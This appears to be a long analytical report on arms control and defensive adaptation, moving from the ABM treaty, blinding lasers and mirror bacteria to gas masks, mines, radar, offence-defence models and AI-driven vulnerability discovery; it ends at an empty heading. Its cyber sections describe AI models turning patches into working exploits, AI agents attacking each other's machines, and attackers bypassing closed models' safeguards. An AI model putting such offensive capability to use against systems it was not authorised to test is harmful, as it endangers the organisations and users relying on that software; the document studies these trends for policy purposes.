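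The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was only partly preventive, since the Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a later protocol cut the limit to one site each. The preventive part banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

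Scientists helped make the case for the treaty. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* that missile defences could not protect against a nuclear attack. They added that the defences would lead both countries to build more missiles, as President Johnson had also warned. Altmann thinks such arguments influenced the negotiations.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence using beam weapons in space. His administration then reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests of such weapons. A 1987 study by the American Physical Society found that crucial parts would need to improve by several orders of magnitude, and by the early 1990s the government had turned away from beam weapons. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, 30 years after signing it, to build defences against smaller nuclear powers. In 2025 President Trump revived the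 idea of defending the whole country against every kind of missile.

Neither treaty required its parties to give up much at first, because a bomb in orbit had few advantages over one on a missile and missile defences worked badly. The United States left the ABM Treaty after coming to believe that a limited defence was useful and possible, though Russia's weakness after the Cold War also made leaving easier.

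### Blinding lasers, 1986 to 1995

In the 1960s, armies began using lasers to measure distances. American companies received their first contracts for laser weapons in 1975 and 1976, according to Peters, who took part in the later negotiations for the campaign group Human Rights Watch. A laser that damages an enemy's gunsight can also destroy the eye of the person looking through it.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that an international Red Cross conference declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent the next nine years changing these governments' minds. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts on the technology, the injuries and the law.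 Experts at one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because some governments had argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

The opportunity for a ban came from the public outcry over land mines, which led France in 1993 to request a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols. Sweden pressed for permission to discuss lasers there too. By January 1995 there was a draft text, and 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed having one at all.

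In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, claiming in a leaflet that it would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The United States was about to produce a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the weapons as a distant prospect.

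In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in favour of a ban. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for 75 rifle lasers, including 25 for training, the first of about 2,500 planned. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban on lasers designed to blind. It cancelled the programme on 5 October, and on 13 October the conference adopted the protocol. Peters cites estimates that the United States had by then spent more than $400 million on such weapons.

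The Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently. SIPRI notes that no earlier treaty on the laws of war had banned both the use and the transfer of a particular weapon. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998) reported the twentieth ratification, and the protocol entered into force six months after that ratification, in July 1998. By July 2024 it had 110 parties, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

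The protocol banning blinding laser weapons still allows lasers that attack optical equipment, even if they blind the person looking through it. This exception is important because soldiers often use binoculars and gunsights. The Red Cross said one of the first victims was an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder during the 1991 Gulf War (Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*). The protocol might not have covered the weapon that injured him.

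### Arguments for and against acting early

Supporters of early bans point to land mines, which were already part of countries' defences when restrictions came. *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that this made the restrictions slower to negotiate and easier to reverse.

Countries ahead in a technology may also gain from a ban. At one of the Red Cross meetings, experts estimated that advanced countries would keep blinding lasers to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. Because the lasers would be cheap and portable, the countries that developed them first would eventually face them too.

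Early rules that fail can still help later negotiators, as the 1868 declaration did. It is harder to tell whether the early rules on bombing helped, because the 1977 rules followed two world wars that killed huge numbers of civilians, and governments might have written them anyway. A poor early rule may also survive because states prefer strengthening an existing text to starting again.

Future weapons are politically difficult to ban mainly because they have no victims yet. When states discussed gas shells in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan argued that nobody could yet prove the shells were cruel. The Red Cross overcame this problem in 1994 by comparing blinding lasers with gas, which people already hated. The cover of its brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

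Generals are reluctant to give up a weapon that might prove decisive. But uncertainty about a weapon's value can also win support for a ban, as it did in 1907, when Britain worried about aircraft. States that expect to lose from a new weapon have good reason to oppose it, though rivals that expect to gain from it can refuse to join a ban.

Another objection is that early definitions fall behind the technology, as happened with expanding bullets. The Lieber Institute recommends defining a weapon by what it does instead of naming a category, but this has the same drawback for inspectors as the Biological Weapons Convention, which defines weapons by purpose. Uppsala University (2026) found that states built the most durable verification systems when they had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Before a weapon exists, states may not feel that danger strongly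 enough to admit inspectors. The laser ban avoided this problem by not requiring inspections.

### The best moment, and a precedent with limits

A 2019 blog post, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the best chance for a ban comes when a usable weapon is imminent but nobody has used it in battle. Governments do not take the danger seriously before this period, which the post calls the "viability window", and afterwards they have the weapon and want to keep it. The post's main example is the ban on blinding lasers, which lacked enough support for years and then passed within months of the lasers going on sale.

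The evidence for a viability window is thin because it rests mostly on one successful case. Aircraft were also close to military use in 1907, which made France, Germany and Italy less willing to renew the ban on bombing. A weapon's imminence seems to help a ban when most governments fear the weapon more than they want it.

Crootof (2015) argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that these lasers were unusually easy to ban because the prohibition was narrow and states knew exactly what they were giving up. States could still use other lasers to aim, kill or temporarily dazzle an enemy. Crootof lists 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, resembles weapons already regulated and is not yet in use. Of the 12, only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

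Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, also published in 2015, takes the opposing view. It treats the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons and argues that their revolutionary effect on warfare makes an early ban more urgent. That may be true, but it doesn't show that states would accept a ban, which is the question Crootof raises. The weapons that would most change the balance of power are probably the hardest to ban in advance.

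Blinding lasers had some military value. The American army had planned to buy thousands, and its lawyers had defended their use as lawful. A Pentagon official later said the department had found no military requirement for blinding people and that many officials were uncomfortable with it. Campaigners probably helped bring about that judgment by forcing a review.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are trying to prevent a danger that is probably years away. All known living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can make the mirror images of these molecules, and someone might eventually assemble them into a living bacterium.

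In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not infect them. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting drugs.

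Scientists and policy experts met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. They broadly agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, would make drug development easier but would be a large step towards a mirror cell. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. None of these statements is legally binding.

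Mirror bacteria meet several of Crootof's conditions. No army has them, and they would make a poor weapon for most governments because nobody could confine them to an enemy's territory. Few laboratories have the skills to work towards them, so funders' decisions can have a large effect. But restraint will be harder to maintain if AI and better tools let more people do the work. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover mirror bacteria made as a weapon, but it does not forbid peaceful research that could produce them.

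### If development took a tenth of the time

Faster technological progress could make a weapons ban come too late. If laser development had run ten times faster, but Sweden and Switzerland had proposed banning blinding lasers at the same stage of development and diplomacy had taken just as long, the weapons could have been fielded before the ban was agreed.

| Interval | What happened | With development ten times faster |
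| --- | --- | --- |
| First American weapon contracts to the 1986 proposal | About 11 years | About 13 months |
| Proposal to the American production contract | Nearly 9 years | About 11 months |
| Proposal to the ban | 9 years | 9 years |
| Production contract to the ban | 6 weeks | About 8 years |

Armies would have had eight years to buy the lasers, train with them and decide they were indispensable. Even if development had been only twice as fast, which is closer to what faster design alone might achieve, the ban would have come roughly four and a half years after the production contract.

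After Norinco advertised its laser in spring 1995, states took only about six months to agree on a ban, so diplomats might have moved faster earlier if the danger had seemed closer. But six months would probably have been too short if states had not already had a draft text, years of medical evidence and a conference they had called mainly because of land mines.

Aviation would have left diplomats even further behind if it had developed ten times faster. The first bombing from an aircraft came 12 years after the balloon ban. At the faster pace, it would have come after about 15 months, well within the ban's five-year term. By the second Hague conference, eight years after the first, delegates would have faced the aircraft of 1979, including jet bombers.

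Waiting for the viability window would therefore be risky. If an army normally took three years to adopt a weapon widely after it was first offered for sale, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to less than four months. Governments would need to gather evidence and draft rules while most people still thought the weapon was science fiction. They could not be sure which drafts they would need, so some of that work would be wasted.

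Scientists and companies may sometimes have to act before governments can. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules, and that the laboratories' decisions about releasing models affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. A laboratory can decide within a day to withhold a model, but its competitors may release a similar one. The biologists who stopped working towards mirror cells face the same problem, although they probably have fewer competitors and more time.

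## How defences catch up with new weapons

If states fail to ban a weapon, the people it threatens need a countermeasure. Somebody has to recognise the threat, work out how the weapon does its damage, design a defence, mass-produce it and get it to everyone exposed. British troops had a crude defence against chlorine gas 11 days after the first attack, but Londoners never had one against the V-2 rockets that hit the city for more than six months.

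### Gas masks, 1915 to 1917

The Allies had reports that Germany was preparing to use gas but "scarcely credited" them, according to *Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918), an editorial in a medical journal. They recognised the threat only when German troops released chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915. Chemists already understood chlorine well, so a first defence came quickly. After a second attack two days later, Canadian soldiers held cloth soaked in water or urine over their faces.

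On 3 May the British army issued 30,000 cotton pads soaked in sodium bicarbonate (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet*). Civilian volunteers sewed the early masks by hand. These masks gave the lungs only limited protection (Canadian War Museum, 2014). Meanwhile, Cluny Macpherson, an army doctor from Newfoundland, fitted a chemically treated flannel hood over a captured German helmet. By 6 June, 45 days after the first attack, British and Canadian troops in France had hoods based on this design.

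The hoods fogged up, irritated the skin and gave soldiers headaches. In late 1915 Germany introduced phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine, and the British army issued two improved hoods within about three months. In August 1916 it began to issue a much better mask with a separate filter box, though the Canadian Corps did not receive it until late November. Mustard gas, introduced in 1917, burned the skin as well as the lungs (Australian War Memorial's *Small box respirator*), so a mask alone no longer gave enough protection.

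### Magnetic mines, 1939 to 1940

A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when a steel ship disturbs the magnetic field around it. Britain had laid some in 1918, and in July 1939 it tested a device for sweeping them. But a sweep has to imitate the exact magnetic change that sets off the mine, and nobody in Britain knew what change set off German mines, according to the chapter *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters* in Roskill's official naval history.

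The navy suspected magnetic mines after sinkings in the first week of the war, and damage to a ship on 16 September confirmed their use. For almost ten weeks after that, the navy had no specimen to examine. Improvised sweeps occasionally exploded a mine. In November mines of all kinds sank 27 merchant ships, and at one point only one of the three deep channels into the Port of London was open. On 23 November observers saw German aircraft drop mines onto mudflats at Shoeburyness, and a team led by Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry made two of them safe the next day (Stanley (2020), in *Minesweeping in the Second World War*).

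One of the navy's two answers was degaussing, which used electric cable to cancel much of a ship's magnetism. According to a 1940 report in New Zealand's Evening Post, *"D.G." Fitting*, engineers had perfected it in about three months, and fitting a ship took between one and 20 days. Roskill compares the effort to arming the entire merchant fleet, except that the navy had planned the arming before the war and had to build the degaussing organisation from nothing.

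The other defence was a better sweep, and the first four trawlers to carry it started work on 28 March 1940, according to Roskill's next chapter, also called *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*. They exploded four mines, but the blasts damaged the trawlers so badly that the navy had to strengthen all seventy it was fitting out.

Britain was lucky that Germany had made only about 1,500 magnetic mines before the war and laid just 470 in the first three months. In spring 1940 Germany reversed the magnetic setting of some mines and added delay devices to others, and in October it introduced mines that responded to sound. Stanley describes Britain responding much faster this time. The navy recovered an acoustic mine the same month, and by the end of the year it was widely fitting ships with a vibrating hammer that set such mines off.

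### Bombers and rockets

German aeroplanes bombed London in 1917, and as late as 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that an aircraft reflected enough radio energy to reveal its position. When war began in September 1939, Britain had about 20 radar stations along its coasts.

Much of the work in those four and a half years went into using the information from radar. From 1936 the air force practised guiding fighters to approaching bombers and built a telephone network to carry reports from radar stations and observers to the controllers. German radar sets were at least as good in 1939, but Germany had no comparable system for directing its fighters.

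The V-2 was a long-range rocket that fell at several times the speed of sound. British intelligence had known about the programme since 1943, and by the summer of 1944 its experts had examined wreckage from a test rocket that crashed in Sweden. They largely understood the weapon before the first one hit London on 8 September 1944, but no gun or fighter could stop it. The attacks ended in March 1945, when advancing Allied armies forced the launch crews to withdraw. In a 1960 test, an American missile shot down a ballistic missile for the first time.

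The V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying a bomb, was a much easier target because it flew only about as fast as a fighter. Germany first launched it at London in June 1944. By late August, British defences were shooting down most of the V-1s that approached, with the help of radar-guided guns and shells that exploded when they came near a target.

| Weapon | First attack | First effective defence | Delay |
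| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorine gas | April 1915 | Hoods for British and Canadian troops in France, June 1915 | 45 days |
| V-1 | June 1944 | Improved guns and fighters, August 1944 | About 11 weeks |
| Acoustic mines | October 1940 | Vibrating hammers, by the end of 1940 | Under 3 months |
| Magnetic mines | September 1939 | Sweeping trawlers, March 1940 | Nearly 7 months |
| Bombers | 1917, for aeroplane raids on London | Radar network, September 1939 | 22 years |
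| V-2 | September 1944 | None in the war; first test interception of a ballistic missile, 1960 | Nearly 16 years |

"Effective" is a generous word for some of these. The hoods were poor, and many bombers still got through in 1940, especially at night.

### Why some answers came quickly

The quick defences adapted existing knowledge or equipment. Chemists knew what neutralised chlorine, and anti-aircraft crews already had guns that could reach a V-1. Degaussing built on Britain's pre-war studies of ships' magnetism, as The Engineer's *November 1945: how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines* recounts. Stopping a V-2 would have taken a new kind of missile, with guidance and computing that nobody had in 1944.

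Having a specimen of the weapon also helped, but only when engineers could act on what they learned from it. They used the captured mine to work out how to build a sweep, but they could use the Swedish wreckage mostly to understand what they were facing.

It is hard to know which preparations to fund in advance. The Admiralty cut a ship designed to explode magnetic mines from its 1939 budget as "unwarranted expenditure". It later used several such ships and found them unsuccessful, so the cut probably did little harm. The research on magnetism was a safer investment than the ship because it helped against several mine designs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

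### Where AI would save time

As with building a weapon, AI would probably save the most time on the mental work, in this case understanding the weapon and designing a countermeasure. It would have helped the navy less in the autumn of 1939, when the engineers were waiting for a mine to analyse.

Slow stages limit how much time AI can save. Suppose engineers take 13 weeks to design a device for 3,000 ships, and shipyards then fit it to 100 ships a week. The whole job takes 43 weeks. If AI makes design ten times faster, the job still takes more than 31 weeks, because fitting the ships takes 30. These figures are illustrative, but distribution often takes the longest because there are so many people, ships or computers to protect.

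Software has this problem too, because a patch can be copied almost for free but somebody still has to install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Many firms depend on old software, have too few security staff and invest heavily only after an attack. AI tools could automate some of this work, but a firm that ignores security may also be slow to buy them.

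### When both sides invest more

AI may help attackers and defenders equally, but the balance between them could still shift. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides increase their investment, this first favours the attacker and later the defender in some kinds of conflict.

Defence can benefit when both sides spend more, as with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

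The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only those that it alone has found, and their expected number is

N × p × (1 − p)

For a system with 1,000 flaws:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker finds | Defender also finds | Attacker alone holds |
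| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 (0.09N) |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 (0.25N) |
| 0.9 | 900 | 810 | 90 (0.09N) |

When attacker and defender both search for flaws, more searching by both sides at first helps the attacker, because they rarely find the same ones. Once each side's chance of finding any given flaw passes 50%, more searching helps the defender, who has already repaired most of what the attacker finds.

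This shift towards defence happens only if the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender can do this against missiles, because interceptors miss and interfere with one another. In their model, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through.

A fall in the number of flaws may also give little protection if the attacker needs only one. In a system with 1,000 flaws, p would have to reach about 0.9993 for there to be an even chance that the attacker holds none.

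### Unequal effort, new flaws and slow repairs

If the attacker finds each of N flaws with probability a and the defender finds each with probability d, the number known only to the attacker is N × a × (1 − d). Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and the defender stays at 0.1 while AI raises the attacker from 0.1 to 0.9. The number known only to the attacker then grows from 90 to 810, and the defender never gains the advantage. Murphy and Stone expect something like this for firms that neglect security. Many of these firms have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but AI makes each additional attack cheaper.

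Attackers and defenders may find the same software flaws, particularly if they use similar AI tools. Suppose both make equal effort, so that each has a probability p of finding any one of N flaws, and their discoveries have a correlation of c. On average, only the attacker will know about N × p × (1 − p) × (1 − c) flaws. With 1,000 flaws, this number peaks when p is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.4 would cut the peak from 250 to 150. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think automated searching could help defenders even before they have found most of their flaws.

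Programmers keep adding flaws, however. If they add 100 a month and the defender finds and repairs a tenth of the total each month, the total settles at 100/0.1 = 1,000. If AI raises the defender's share to nine-tenths but also leads programmers to write so much more code that they add 1,000 flaws a month, the total settles at about 1,111, slightly more than before.

Slow repair changes the result even more. On a computer with no repairs installed, the attacker can use every flaw it has found, so at p = 0.9 it has 900 usable flaws instead of 90. If a third of computers are fully up to date and the rest have no repairs, the average number of usable flaws rises from 97 at p = 0.1 to 417 at p = 0.5 and 630 at p = 0.9. In this version of the model, more searching by both sides can eventually help defenders only if more than half of all computers are up to date.

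### Whether defence keeps pace

Those who expect defence to win point out that defenders usually have more money than attackers and legitimate access to what they are protecting. Kapoor and Narayanan make the second point about software. A company can also search its code for flaws before release, when outsiders may not have seen it. Murphy and Stone recount that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it fixed before the affected version came out.

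Defenders also have a stronger reason to spend when they have more to lose. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of $10,000 worth of drones that could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would pay for any defence that cost less than the carrier, so the carrier's value is an upper limit on the damage. But that limit is very high, since a $5 billion defence would be consistent with the argument and still leave the attacker with an enormous cost advantage. Sometimes, as with the V-2, no defence is available at any price.

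Many attacks require several successes in a row, so a defender can stop them by blocking any one step. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, for example, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. An intruder with a 50% chance of getting past each of four independent barriers has only about a 6% chance of getting past all four. The opposing view is that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to stop every attack. This is truest of weapons whose damage spreads or cannot be undone.

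A third group thinks the balance between attack and defence rarely shifts for long. Tabarrok (2023) observes in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that deaths in war per head of population show almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons changed greatly. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. He suggests that a technology that favours attack both helps and harms attackers, because they usually have to defend as well. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers.

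Several replies to the essay point out that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, because they also depend on politics, medicine and how often states choose to fight. Cannons made castles much less useful, while machine guns and barbed wire made attacks in the First World War extremely deadly for the attackers. NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes the balance as constantly shifting. Nuclear weapons are an even bigger problem for the argument. They have killed few people since 1945 mainly because states have not used them, and the threat of retaliation explains that better than any defence does.

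The computer scientist Wei Dai replied to Tabarrok that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. In that case, the suggestion that attackers have to protect themselves is not reassuring.

Tabarrok's evidence justifies some scepticism about predictions of sudden dominance. In a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves noted that forecasts of changes in the balance between offence and defence have often been wrong. Before the First World War, for instance, European governments failed to see how strongly new weapons favoured defence.

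### Changes too fast for adaptation

Even if the balance always recovers, serious damage can occur first. The near-closure of the Port of London lasted weeks and would hardly show on a graph covering six centuries. Another reply to Tabarrok suggests that a fixed delay in defence could become decisive as attacks speed up. Users who install a patch within 20 days are safe if attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. If AI cuts that time to three days, the same users are exposed for 17 days.

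In the Second World War, Germany introduced its first acoustic mines about 13 months after its first magnetic ones. If German development had run ten times faster, the gap would have been about six weeks, though this is only a rough comparison. Britain took almost seven months to field a good magnetic sweep, so it would have faced acoustic mines, and probably several later types, before it could sweep the magnetic ones effectively. Faster design would have helped the British too, but they would still have had to find a specimen of each type and refit their ships.

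Germany's factories would have faced the same kind of limit. Germany was short of magnetic mines throughout the first winter, and better designs alone would not have produced more.

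## Cyberattack and cyberdefence with AI

Copying software doesn't require a factory, so AI can speed up cyberattack and cyberdefence more directly than it can speed up laying or clearing mines. Cybersecurity is also unusually well measured, because public catalogues list known software flaws and which ones attackers have used.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner did not allow, such as read private files. A well-meaning researcher who finds one usually reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who look after its code. They check the report, write a repair and release it, and the flaw gets a number in an international catalogue. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the repair.

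Researchers often set a deadline for publishing a flaw so that maintainers cannot ignore their reports. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, and can allow 14 more if a fix is close, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities.

Attackers can exploit a flaw before the software's maintainers know about it. They can also wait for the fix, use it to work out the flaw, and attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report on research by Google's threat analysts, suggests that hackers have become faster mostly at the second. In one case, a security firm's AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week.

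A repair can even help attackers before users can install it. Firefox's code is open, so its repairs are visible before they reach users in an update. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### What the 2026 figures measure

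By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with another count, which had reached 97,664 by the next morning, up from 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

The number of software flaws catalogued mostly reflects how hard people are looking for them. Many of these flaws had been in the code for years, where attackers could also have found them, so a record year for discoveries may be good news. Part of the growth is administrative. More organisations are now allowed to issue catalogue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation.

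Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), found that the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of the year was 1.4% of the number published. The ratio was still about 1.4% in November. At that ratio, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited grows as more are published, from 700 when 50,000 are published to 1,400 when 100,000 are.

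Over a longer period the ratio has fallen, from 2.7% in late 2023, because exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a similar pattern in figures from Cisco's security researchers. Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Google's analysts found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, an annual rate about two-thirds higher than the 127 found in all of 2025.

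Attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but the increase is much smaller than the headline total suggests. The 1.4% understates the chance that a new flaw will ever be exploited, because attacks can begin months or years after publication. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Flaws found with AI do not seem especially dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%.

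Microsoft's October update fixed 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. Before June, the company had fixed an average of about 100 a month. The increase is evidence of how much a rich company can repair in its own code, but not of how many customers installed the update. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of flaws fixed is a poor measure of safety because flaws differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit.

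None of these figures measures harm. A single flaw in software that every hospital uses could do more harm than a thousand flaws in programs that few people use.

### Project Glasswing and the queue for repairs

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser (VulnCheck, 2026). It withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could find flaws in important software first. Anthropic also searches open-source programs for flaws and keeps a public ledger of what it finds.

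In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported the same figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November, lists more fixes. The two records had already disagreed in September, when VulnCheck found 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The table compares the November dashboard with the figures from May, which were quoted at the time on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

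| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports awaiting repair tripled even though the share repaired doubled. Over those months Anthropic's totals grew by about 150 reports and 23 repairs a week. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the queue, even if no new reports arrived. The estimate is rough because many reports were recent and maintainers will decide that some flaws are not worth fixing.

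Claude's findings also wait for human review before the reports go out. By November, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this review is the slowest part of the process. When Anthropic skips it, the maintainers have to do the checking. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

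The ledger covers only open-source software, much of which depends on a few volunteers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find and quietly repair flaws in their own products, and that those repairs never appear in the ledger. The ledger therefore understates what the project has achieved, but it is good evidence that small open-source projects cannot keep up with the flaws AI finds.

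### How long a head start lasts

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another scheme and now offers three levels of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI's trusted access programme is similar, with fewer restrictions on security work for users who verify their identity. Both companies want defenders to have the strongest models before attackers get comparable ones. This lead time is a kind of adaptation buffer, the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its spread to many actors.

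The buffer ends, at the latest, when someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, because no company can then refuse a user's requests. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups use different tests, so the newer figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

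Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this progress has made the debate over who should have access pointless. That seems too strong, since defenders who act quickly can repair a lot in six months. But if maintainers use the full 90 days to write a repair and organisations then take 43 days to install it, the median in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, those two steps take 133 days. That leaves only about 50 to 80 days of the head start for finding and checking the flaws.

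Open-source maintainers have been slower than that. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, they had repaired 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic tries to report the most serious flaws first, so the early repairs should be worth more than their share of the total. But attackers who can bypass a closed model's safeguards do not have to wait for an open model.

### Contests between AI systems

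DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and teams built AI systems to find and repair them without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

These results show that AI can do the whole job from discovery to repair, at least in code that the defender can read. But nobody was attacking the programs at the time, so the results can't be used to compare attack with defence.

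*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents' performance in attack and defence over 23 matches on a commercial hacking platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams had identical, deliberately flawed computers. Each team used one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. With two teams per match, this gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

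| What counted as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Attack: the agent got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: the agent repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: it also kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defence: it also kept the attacker out for the whole match | 15.2% |

By the easiest standard, defenders did almost twice as well as attackers, and the difference was statistically significant. Attackers' success rate was higher under the stricter standards, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly, but with so few matches the difference could have been due to chance.

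The stricter standards are closer to what a real organisation needs. A hospital gains little from a repair that shuts down its patient records, or from one that fixes one flaw while an intruder uses another. The defending agents also began with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address. The matches are weak evidence about today's systems because the model dates from May 2025, fifteen minutes is very short, and the machines varied in difficulty. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software, and they conclude that defenders should adopt such tools.

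### Organisations that patch slowly

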